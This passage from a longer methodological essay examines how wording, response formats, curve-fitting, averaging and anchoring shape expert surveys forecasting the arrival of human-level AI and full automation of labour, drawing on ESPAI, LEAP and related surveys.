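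Testing all three features together does not require a large sample for each version, because every comparison uses the whole sample. In 2023, 2,488 people answered either the tasks question or the occupations question. Dividing that many people evenly among eight versions would put 311 in each. To measure the effect of the preceding questions, analysts would compare the 1,244 people who got them with the 1,244 who did not, since the other two features would be balanced across both groups. If the outcome is the share of people who see at least an even chance within 50 years, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points.

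If the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" still matters when everything else is equal, the cause could be a pure framing effect, or respondents could have different events in mind. A further version of the question could separate these explanations by stating that an occupation means the set of tasks its workers do, and that it can count as automatable without anyone losing a job. Any remaining gap would be a framing effect.

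The organisers could also ask a few people both questions in a row. Someone who answers 2050 for tasks and 2110 for occupations could then explain which job she expects to take the extra sixty years to automate.

### From three answers to a curve

All the dates in the table above combine answers from ESPAI's two response formats, so the analysts need a full curve for each person.

The gamma curves they use start at zero today and level off at 100%. Two numbers fix each curve, a shape k and a scale θ, which is in years. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

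F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each person, the analysts find the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers, by minimising the sum of the squared misses:

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year then gives the combined curve.

An imaginary respondent who gave the median answer to each HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format in 2023 would give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, with 10%, 50% and 88% at those three points.

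If she had been in the other half of the sample, the survey would have asked for her probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, which are 24%, 50% and 81% on her curve. Respondents were assigned to the two halves at random, so the answers from that half should have been similar.

| Years from the survey | Chance of HLMI on her curve | Median answer in the fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
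| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

No gamma curve passes through all three of the fixed-years answers. One with k = 1.25 and θ = 42 comes close, giving 13%, 27% and 51%, and it reaches 50% after 39 years. The typical answers therefore put a 50% chance about 20 years away with fixed probabilities and nearly 40 years away with fixed years. The full data show a similar gap, with 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 for fixed years.

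The last step is to average the curves. At 20 years, one of these two curves is at 50% and the other at 27%, so their average is about 38%. The average reaches 50% after 27 years. Averaging everyone's curves gave the published figure of 24 years, or 2047.

### When the curve outruns the answers

The fitted curve matters far more for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 matches these answers almost exactly. It reaches 50% after 158 years, around 2181, though the fixed-years questions covered dates only up to 2073.

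A respondent who gives full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2073 might think it has little chance after that, or that it will probably come in the 2080s. Either belief fits her answers, but the gamma curve allows neither, because it must eventually reach 100% and its smooth shape determines how fast. Even the mean probability of FAOL within 50 years, which a few confident people pull upwards, was only 25%. So for the fixed-years half of the sample, the 50% date comes entirely from extending the curves beyond 50 years. The published date of 2116 depends partly on researchers' forecasts and partly on the choice of the gamma distribution.

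People in the fixed-probabilities format estimated directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL, and their median answer was 70. That is 50 years later than the HLMI answer in the same format, so the gap between tasks and occupations doesn't depend on extrapolation.

### Why the format matters

Fixed years gave later dates than fixed probabilities in all three published surveys, and the pattern extends well beyond HLMI. For retail salespeople, the median respondent given fixed years put a 50% chance on automation by 2043, while about 85% of those given fixed probabilities put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier. The event is the same in both formats, so the difference must come from how respondents produce a number in each.

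Some of the shift may come from respondents misreading the question. As an earlier section mentioned, a few fixed-years respondents seem to have divided 100% among the three dates. Someone who writes 10%, 30% and 60% this way means a 40% chance by the middle date and a 100% chance by the last, but the analysts would read 30% and 60%. That makes the forecast too late, which is the direction of the observed effect. The analysts removed answers adding up to 100% only from people who had also given falling probabilities somewhere, and they found seven such people. They would have missed anyone whose shares rose every time, and the published results don't show how many such people there were.

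Misreading is unlikely to explain a doubling of the distance, though. Another part of the effect may come from how easily sceptics can express their view in each format. A sceptic can simply enter 0% for all three fixed years, but "never" or "centuries away" is an awkward answer to a question that asks for a number of years. The raw FAOL answers fit this explanation, since at least 15% of fixed-years respondents gave 0% even for 50 years ahead.

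### A survey in which the curves crossed

A survey on a different subject suggests that the format effect varies, so analysts couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of years. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public in May 2024 when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. They invited the researchers from the author list that ESPAI had compiled in 2023. A random half gave the probability that such a system already existed, would exist by 2034 and would exist by 2100. The other half gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

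The researchers' median answers were 1%, 25% and 70% for the fixed dates, and 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the fixed probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, which let them compare the two halves year by year. The table gives the median probability among AI researchers.

| By the year | Fixed dates | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 22% | 8% |
| 2034 | 30% | 12% |
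| 2040 | 37% | 31% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% |
| 2060 | 53% | 65% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% |

Respondents given fixed dates gave higher probabilities than the other half for the next two decades, but lower ones for the second half of the century. The two groups' answers were about equal around 2050. In ESPAI, the fixed-years answers were lower at every time horizon, so the two surveys found the same direction of wording effect only for the far future.

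Dreksler and colleagues tested whether the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats gave different median forecasts and found no significant difference (p = 0.88). Their test, which pooled the researchers with the public, compared the years in which people's curves cross 50%, and the medians of the two formats meet at just that point. For 2030, however, one format gives a probability nearly three times as high as the other.

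One fairly clear cause of the later divergence is that respondents could not answer "never" in the fixed-probabilities format. In a separate question, half the researchers gave a chance of 10% or more that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. Anyone who gave more than 10% could not coherently name a year when the chance of such a system reaches 90%. Many of them named one anyway, which pushed the late part of the curve up.

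The early difference is harder to explain. The middle date drew similar answers in the two surveys, 25% for subjective experience within 10 years and 30% for HLMI within 20. People may start low at the first date, finish high at the last and put something moderate between them, without paying enough attention to how far apart the dates are. ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, which was the first date on their list. In the subjective experience survey, 10 years was the second date, after "now". The events are different, so this is only suggestive. But in the fixed-probabilities format, researchers expected HLMI sooner than subjective experience, with medians of 20 and 26 years for an even chance, so the order of the two events depends on the format.

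The researchers' guesses about one another support the same conclusion. When asked what the median AI researcher would say, respondents giving years guessed 2049.5, and the true median was 2050. Those giving probabilities guessed 50% for 2034, but the true median was 25%. Respondents may have found it easy to guess that colleagues would name a round year like 2050, and may have been tempted to say 50% when they had no idea.

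### How much the averaging adds

Gamma curves have only two adjustable numbers, so they can match two answers exactly but usually not three. Dreksler and colleagues had planned to use them but dropped them for this reason. Instead, they tried a series of more flexible curves until one came within a year, or one percentage point, of all of a respondent's three answers, and they excluded the 9% of respondents for whom no curve did.

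Adamczewski did something similar to the 2023 ESPAI answers in a reanalysis that AI Impacts published in December 2024. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the survey paper, presented new charts and open-source code on the AI Impacts blog the same month. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the original fits extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error treats this like any other ten-point miss, although it turns real doubt into near certainty. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits had been acceptable and the bad ones had little combined effect.

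How the curves are combined matters more. ESPAI takes the mean probability for each year, which lets a confident minority set the early dates. If one respondent in five gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2027 and the rest give it none, the mean is 10%. The published forecast does reach 10% in 2027, but the median fixed-years respondent reached 10% in 2033. For FAOL within 20 years, the mean answer was 12% and the median was 2%.

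Adamczewski preferred the median, though with very low confidence that it was an improvement. When he looked at forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100, he found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The mean then falls in the middle, where there are few respondents, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other when a few respondents switch.

Other ways of combining the answers fail. The mean of the raw years for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000, because each "never" counts as 100 million years. Some forecasters recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, because an ordinary mean barely changes when a forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%. If the other forecast is 10%, the ordinary mean falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric method fails in ESPAI because many people's curves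 reach 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole result zero.

The table gives the year in which forecasts in the 2023 survey reach a 50% chance, so readers can compare the effects of these choices with the effects of wording.

| Change | Years of a 50% chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI to FAOL | 2047 to 2116 | 69 years |
| HLMI, fixed probabilities to fixed years | 2040 to 2057 | 17 years |
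| HLMI, fixed probabilities, from averaged curves to the median raw answer | 2040 to 2043 | 3 years |
| HLMI, fixed years, from averaged curves to the median raw answer | 2057 to 2063 | 6 years |
| FAOL, from the published figure to Adamczewski's rerun of the same method | 2116 to 2110 | 6 years |

Using median raw answers instead of averaged curves would widen the format's effect on the HLMI forecast from 17 years to 20. Zhang and colleagues' way of combining the 2016 answers moved the HLMI forecast by three years. Adamczewski's preferred method gives 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL that are very similar to the published ones, so the gap of roughly 70 years between them remains.

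The choice between means and medians matters much more away from the middle of the curve. With mean probabilities, the 80% date is 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. Adamczewski's headline forecast pools the answers to both questions and uses medians, and its 80% date is 2103. That is seven years earlier than the mean-based date for HLMI alone, even though the pool includes the much later FAOL answers. The date is earlier because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the most doubtful respondents' answers are.

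### One date for both questions

Adamczewski's pooled forecast has a 50% date of 2073. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers because he expects people to quote a single number whatever the organisers do, and two numbers let them pick the one they like. Of the 20 papers he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date.

The pooled date does stop people from choosing between the task and occupation dates. But if respondents thought the two questions described different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither. If only the change from "tasks" to "occupations" shifted their answers, 2073 is a compromise between two dates that are each biased by an unknown amount. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this undefined. He replies that the published HLMI date, 2047, already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities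 answers, so anyone who objects to pooling should object to that date as well.

He also gave the two questions equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers, because more than twice as many people had answered about HLMI. Counting every respondent once would have given the HLMI answers 69% of the weight and produced an earlier date.

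## Anchors, example odds and menus of scenarios

ESPAI's fixed-years questions show people three dates before they give a forecast. Other surveys print baselines, example odds or whole scenarios. Any of these can act as an anchor and pull answers towards it. In experiments on ordinary quantities, estimates typically move by a third to a half of the distance between two anchors, and professionals are affected almost as much as students. The two most debated cases in AI surveys come from the institute that runs LEAP. In 2023 it found that the median chance people gave to human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when odds replaced percentages. In 2025 it offered its panel three scenarios for AI progress, and critics thought even the slowest was too ambitious.

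### How a number pulls an answer

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

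Psychologists often describe the strength of an anchor with an index:

index = (difference between the estimates) / (difference between the anchors)

An index of 0% means people ignored the anchor, and 100% means they moved the whole way with it. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 36%.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. They also gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

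Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that anchoring works through selective recall rather than adjustment. When people consider whether an answer could be as high as the anchor, they recall facts that would make it so, and those facts then influence their estimate. In one of their experiments, one group considered whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below 20°C, and another considered whether it was above or below 5°C. The first group was then quicker to recognise words related to summer, and the second was quicker with winter words. Adjusting a number away from the anchor would not explain this difference.

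Both mechanisms probably operate, and they call for different remedies. More effort should help people who adjust too little, but people whose recall is skewed may only recall more of the same facts. Mussweiler, Strack and a colleague tested a remedy for skewed recall by having German car experts value a used car after hearing someone else's figure. The figure moved the experts' valuations much less when they first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

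### Estate agents and dice

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students in Tucson, Arizona, inspect a house and read a ten-page packet about it. They varied the asking price in the packet. An independent appraisal had put the house at $74,900.

| Asking price in the packet | Agents' mean valuation | Students' mean valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $65,900 | $67,811 | $63,571 |
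| $83,900 | $75,190 | $72,196 |
| Anchoring index | 41% | 48% |

Only 21 agents took part, but Northcraft and Neale got a similar result with a second house and more than twice as many agents. When the asking price rose from $119,900 to $149,900, the agents' mean valuation rose from $114,204 to $128,754, an anchoring index of 49%. Most of that rise came from the first $10,000 added to the asking price, so the anchor's effect didn't grow steadily with its size. The agents mostly denied that the asking price had influenced them, while the students were more willing to admit it.

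Some of the shift may have been reasonable, since sellers know something about their houses and an asking price can reflect that. Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested an uninformative anchor by having German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter in an invented case. Those who rolled a total of nine chose eight months on average, and those who rolled three chose five months, an anchoring index of 50%.

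In replications, anchors that people could take as informative have had stronger effects than plainly meaningless ones. Klein and colleagues, whose forbid-or-allow result appeared earlier, also put four anchoring questions to 6,344 people in 36 samples. In one, half the people considered whether San Francisco was more than 1,500 miles from New York before estimating the distance, and the other half considered whether it was less than 6,000 miles away. All four effects appeared, and the gaps between the groups ranged from a little over one standard deviation to more than two. Because the researchers supplied these anchors, people could take them as hints. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a famous experiment in which an arbitrary price changed how much money people wanted for listening to unpleasant noises. They found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

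Informative anchors are the relevant kind for AI surveys, because respondents know that specialists wrote the questions. One LEAP question included a misleading anchor of this kind. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American working hours would involve generative AI in 2030, and gave 2% as the latest estimate. The economists who made that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%. An expert who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth from 2% should have said 37% on the new baseline, while one who had the level in mind should still say 18%. The published forecasts don't show how many experts reasoned in each way.

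### Answer options as a hint

People can infer what is normal from the answer options, even when no question asks about a particular number. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 German adults how much television they watched a day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half".

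Both sets of options divide people at two and a half hours, so the shares who reported watching more than that should match. But they were 16.2% in the first group and 37.5% in the second. The standard error of this 21-point gap is about 7.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Few people keep count of how much television they watch. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that respondents assumed the researchers had put the average viewer near the middle of the scale, and placed themselves by comparison. People shown the higher range also thought that the average German watched more.

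AI researchers have much less to go on when forecasting general AI than viewers have when reporting last week's television viewing. They could therefore take the years and probabilities in an ESPAI question as a similar hint about what the organisers consider a sensible answer.

### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

The largest known wording effect on a question about human extinction came from changing the answer format and adding example odds. In a survey published in 2023, the institute behind LEAP asked some people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the odds as "1 in X", after showing them the odds of some familiar unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and the median answer was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard, who cited the result in the argument about LEAP, calculated that the wording had changed the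 answer by a factor of 750,000.

The respondents were members of the public, not AI researchers. The survey accompanied a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. Answering in percentages, the median specialist gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%.

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 530. A government that believed the first estimate would spend heavily on prevention, but the second would not justify that spending.

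The lower estimate isn't obviously more careful. Mammal species last very roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction in any 77-year period. Humans are much more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but the median odds would make them more than a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species, even with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses added to the natural dangers. More likely, people in each group had no number in mind and relied on whatever cues were in the question, as the construction view predicts.

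Part of the effect may not come from anchoring. Very small probabilities are hard to state as percentages. Someone who answers in whole numbers and thinks extinction extremely unlikely, but not impossible, has to write 1%. Careless answers from people who believe the chance is near zero also err mostly upward, because nobody can answer below 0%. Suppose everyone believes the chance is practically zero, and their answers scatter around that belief with a standard deviation of 2 points. If everyone whose answer would have been negative writes 0%, the average is 0.8%.

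These difficulties can't account for most of the gap, however. Scatter raises the average, but the institute reported medians, and in this example half the people would still write 0%. Rounding up would bring the median to 1% at most, which is still 150,000 times 1 in 15 million. People could also express a 5% chance in the odds format, as 1 in 20. So the percentage scale raised answers, the examples lowered them, or both.

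The test changed the notation and added examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Four versions of the question would separate them, using percentages or odds, each with and without examples. A fifth could give examples of more likely events, such as rolling a six. If the median moved towards 1 in 6, the examples would be acting as anchors rather than helping respondents understand small probabilities.

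Bouchard thought that the percentage format itself might be an anchor. Murphy replied that the 2023 result concerns the measurement of very low probabilities and that framing is mainly a matter of phrasing. Murphy's distinction helps in judging how far the result applies. The answer moved by five percentage points. Few readers would notice if a change of format moved a forecast from 50% to 45%, so the test is a poor reason to distrust estimates of when general AI will have an even chance of arriving.

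The risk figures in ESPAI may depend on the answer format, which is a reason to be careful with them. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. All those versions asked for percentages. Researchers may well give steadier answers than the public, and many have thought about the subject for longer, but a version that asked for odds would test this.

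### Slow, moderate or rapid

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, gave panellists three descriptions of what AI could do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone was using it. An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a professional and cost no more than that professional's pay for the same working time.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
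| Freelance software | About half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances that improve on existing technology | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that need a publisher's normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
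| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Panellists had to divide 100% among these three scenarios, with no "none of these" option. The average expert gave 28% to slow, 49% to moderate and 23% to rapid.

Bouchard argued that the slow scenario is close to AGI, because in it AI does much of the work of research assistants, software engineers, travel agents and musicians. On this argument, a fair menu would begin with a world in which AI nearly stalls or improves only modestly. Bouchard later pointed to household robots. Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect rapid progress, predict that a general household robot will arrive in mid-2032, after the slow scenario's deadline. The comparison is loose, because the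 scenario's robots are slower and need help. Another commenter on Bouchard's post objected that calling such a world "slow" suggests to panellists that AI is already most of the way to AGI.

The organisers read the same text very differently, and in the report's first edition Murphy and colleagues summarised the slow scenario as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Tereick, the grant-maker who defended the survey, thought most of the abilities it described were close to what AI could do in 2025, and that doing some of a travel agent's tasks is quite different from replacing travel agents.

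The software part of the scenario now looks much less demanding than Bouchard thought. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people about three hours, on a benchmark run by the evaluation organisation METR. AI agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But the complaint about the menu still stands, because a panellist who expected a stall had no way to say so, however wrong that expectation turned out to be.

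Murphy's main defence was that the question asked which scenario would match best, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario should still choose it, and someone who expected more than the rapid scenario should choose that one. The instructions added that panellists might see slow progress in some abilities and faster progress in others, and should pick the best overall match. Murphy also argued that extra scenarios would lengthen the survey. The team had developed and tested versions with a section on current abilities, but longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse. The question was meant to be short and to cover the middle of the range, while other questions in the survey covered the extremes. Tereick conceded that an option for progress below all three scenarios might have been better.

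The wording "best matching" makes clear which option a pessimist should choose, but the menu may still have influenced people's judgement. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems", and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full list gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw the list with several major causes removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it reached only 14%, and car mechanics made a similar mistake.

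Later research found that people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options they see. A simple model of this is

reported share = λ/n + (1 − λ)x

where n is the number of options, x is the share the person would give an option after careful thought, and λ is the weight on an even split. Suppose that λ is 0.3 for the average LEAP expert. With three options, 10 points of every answer come from the even split, and the careful part contributes 18 points to slow, 39 to moderate and 13 to rapid.

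If respondents choose the "best matching" option, a new fourth option, "little or no progress", should attract only people who would otherwise have chosen slow, so the two lowest options together should still get 28%. In the model, however, each option gets 7.5 points from the even split, and the two lowest together get 33%. Moderate falls to 46.5% and rapid to 20.5%.

LEAP could run this experiment on its own panel. With 339 experts, each half would have about 170. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points. That is small enough to detect the 5-point rise at the bottom, but the 2.5-point fall in the rapid share might go undetected. For now, the 28% for slow could mean that panellists found the scenario a sensible floor or that the menu persuaded them it was.

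### A share of votes is not a probability

The same question had a second fault. Its answers were forecasts of what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. In the first edition of the report, Murphy and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

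The organisers used this metaprediction because they can count a panel's votes and so reward accurate forecasts. They couldn't score a direct forecast, since nobody can look up whether AI progress was "rapid".

To see how a vote share relates to a probability, let p be a panellist's probability that the rapid scenario will be the best match, a the share of the panel she expects to choose it if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect on average is

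s = pa + (1 − p)b

Three very different panellists can arrive at the same answer.

| | Chance that rapid is the best match (p) | Votes for rapid if it is (a) | Votes for rapid if it isn't (b) | Expected share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Ben | 0% | any | 23% | 23% |
| Cara | 30% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

Ana trusts the panel to agree on what happened, so the share of votes she expects for rapid progress equals the probability she gives it. Ben is certain that progress won't be rapid, but he expects nearly a quarter of his colleagues to say it was. Cara thinks rapid progress is more likely than Ana does, and she expects the panel to disagree about it. The expected share equals the probability when, on average, as many panelists wrongly vote against rapid progress as wrongly vote for it. This is guaranteed if the panel is unanimous and right, and otherwise happens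 only by chance.

Ana expects the panel to be unanimous, so the actual share will be either 0% or 100%, never 23%. Bouchard gave the example of a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Someone who sees a 49% chance of an eruption may sensibly answer 0%, since that is the more likely outcome. The best answer depends on the scoring. LEAP penalises the squared error, which makes 23% Ana's best answer. If it penalised the absolute error, her best answer would be 0%, with an expected miss of 23 points, against about 35 for an answer of 23%.

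Few panellists can have worked this out during a long survey. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as though the question were about probability. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of vote shares and probabilities, in unknown proportions.

Murphy at first defended the use of probabilities and agreed only to add the words "best matching". Bouchard credits the blogger titotal with persuading the institute of the larger point. By 2 December 2025, about three weeks after publication, the institute had changed both the report and its public summary. In both, 23% is now the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The report now matches the question, but the change can't show what each panellist had in mind.

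### The question again, with an anchor in it

A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public for the probability that each of the three scenarios would be picked by more members of an expert panel than any other scenario. It told respondents to consider their uncertainty about both how capable AI would be and how much the experts would disagree about it.

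The average AI professional gave 38% to slow, 46% to moderate and 16% to rapid, and the economists' averages were within about two points of these. Murphy and colleagues' vote-share question had produced a lower figure for slow, a higher one for rapid and almost the same one for moderate. The similar figure for moderate is a little surprising, because a panellist like Ben, who is sure that moderate progress will win with about half the votes, should have gone from answering 50% to close to 100%. Perhaps few panellists resembled Ben, or perhaps people answer both questions by dividing 100% according to how plausible each scenario feels.

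Anchoring could also be responsible, because the new question told respondents that an earlier panel had, on average, expected 29.8% of votes for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The organisers presumably included these figures as background, and they are useful for forecasting how experts will vote. But they also came from a trustworthy source and were printed beside the answer box, much like the asking price in the estate agents' packets. A split ballot that showed the figures to only half the sample would have measured their effect.

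Comparing answers across surveys is a weak way to measure the effect of wording. In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel an abridged version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist on the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, while the median economist in the main survey gave it 10%. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences between the samples, or in when people answered, could explain this. If such differences can double the median estimate, a gap of a few points between two surveys with different wordings shows very little about the effect of wording.

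Murphy promised in November 2025 to share more about LEAP's framing tests, but the Forecasting Research Institute seems to have published no results so far. Its account of the spring 2026 wave includes none, although that wave's AGI question asks for a probability, which avoids the confusion over vote shares.

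## Do trends survive when the wording stays the same?

People who run AI surveys often concede that wording distorts the dates they publish, but argue that changes in those dates are still informative. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that asking similar questions at different times can show how experts respond to events such as the release of GPT-3. The evidence only partly supports this. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents moved their dates for general AI earlier whether the question was about tasks or occupations, and both response formats showed the same shift. But the dates for occupations moved nearly four times as far as those for tasks, and between 2016 and 2022 the two sets of dates had moved in opposite directions.

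### Tasks and occupations

The table shows how far the date for a 50% chance moved between rounds, calculated from the dates that Grace and colleagues published.

| | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2016 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1 year earlier | 13 years earlier | 14 years earlier |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 26 years later | 48 years earlier | 22 years earlier |

In 2023, the FAOL date was 69 years later than the HLMI date, a gap about five times as large as the HLMI date's shift between 2016 and 2023. Anyone who compared the 2016 HLMI date with the 2023 FAOL date would wrongly conclude that the forecast for general AI had moved 55 years later.

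Respondents in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, or 2061. Respondents in 2022 expected it in 38 years, or 2060, so they seem to have had a settled belief about the date. If they had simply picked a number of years that sounded right, they would have said 45 again, which would have put HLMI in 2067. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by October 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 24 years, or 2047.

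The FAOL dates are much less steady. The forecast for full automation was 122 years away in 2016, 142 in 2022 and 93 in 2023. It is hard to think of news that would make researchers postpone the automation of all jobs without changing their date for all tasks. Chance is a likelier cause, since at most 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Small differences in their answers have a large effect because the 50% date depends heavily on extending curves beyond the years people were asked about.

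Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. They compared the average number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI or FAOL, after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends. The average fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (confidence interval 8 to 17) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (13 to 62). Both falls are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the FAOL fall is uncertain because its interval is so wide.

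The two falls may also reflect the same change of mind. In the published forecasts, the waits for HLMI and FAOL each shrank by a little over a third between 2022 and 2023. Researchers who came to think that AI was advancing 50% faster would shorten every wait by a third, which takes more years off a long wait than a short one. The forecasts for particular jobs roughly fit this pattern, except that the forecast for truck drivers did not change. In the same test, the wait fell by 6 years for AI surgeons, by 22 for AI researchers, and by 32 for the occupation each respondent thought would be among the last to be automated.

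The trend also depends on which part of the forecast people quote. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI moved two years later, and the date for FAOL moved one year later. As years pass without HLMI, respondents have to push back their earliest dates even if they are becoming more confident that it will come by mid-century.

### The two response formats

The best evidence that a trend can survive a wording effect comes from comparing response formats. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that people who filled in years put HLMI 29 years away, while people who filled in probabilities put it 46 years away. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. Both fell by 12 years, so the gap stayed at 17 years.

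A question's wording can add a fixed number of years to the time until the forecast date, or it can multiply that time, which exaggerates any trend. If asking for probabilities had multiplied the time by the same factor in both years, the 2023 figure would have been about 27 years, not 34. A fixed addition fits better, though two rounds are too few to establish a rule.

No fitted dates by format are available for 2016, but AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median raw answers, which can be compared with the 2023 medians in an earlier section. In the fixed-probabilities format, the comparison uses the date by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave probabilities, so the comparison needs a probability that appears in both rounds. For HLMI that is 30%, which the median respondent gave for 40 years ahead in 2016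 and for 20 years ahead in 2023.

| Event and format | Chance compared | Date in 2016 | Date in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 50% | 2056 | 2043 | 13 years earlier |
| HLMI, fixed years | 30% | 2056 | 2043 | 13 years earlier |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 50% | 2106 | 2093 | 13 years earlier |
| FAOL, fixed years | 3% | 2066 | about 2047 | about 19 years earlier |

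The last date comes from drawing a straight line between the 2023 medians of 2% for 20 years ahead and 10% for 50 years ahead.

The match is closer than such noisy data would lead us to expect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump by ten years when a few respondents answer differently, and only about 50 people answered each version of the FAOL question in 2016. Still, all four rows shifted one to two decades in the same direction. The FAOL answers in years moved no further than the HLMI answers, so some of the large swings in the published FAOL date probably come from curve-fitting.

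### A trend that one question showed and others did not

In ESPAI's results on risk, the trend did depend on the question. In every round, the organisers asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average share for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. In 2022 and 2023, the organisers also asked the two direct questions about extinction described in the first section, one on AI advances in general and one on loss of control, and neither average changed by much more than a point.

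Researchers' underlying fear is unlikely to have fallen by five points in a little over a year. Answers to the five-outcome question alone suggest that it fell by a third, but the average for AI advances in general rose by half a point, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

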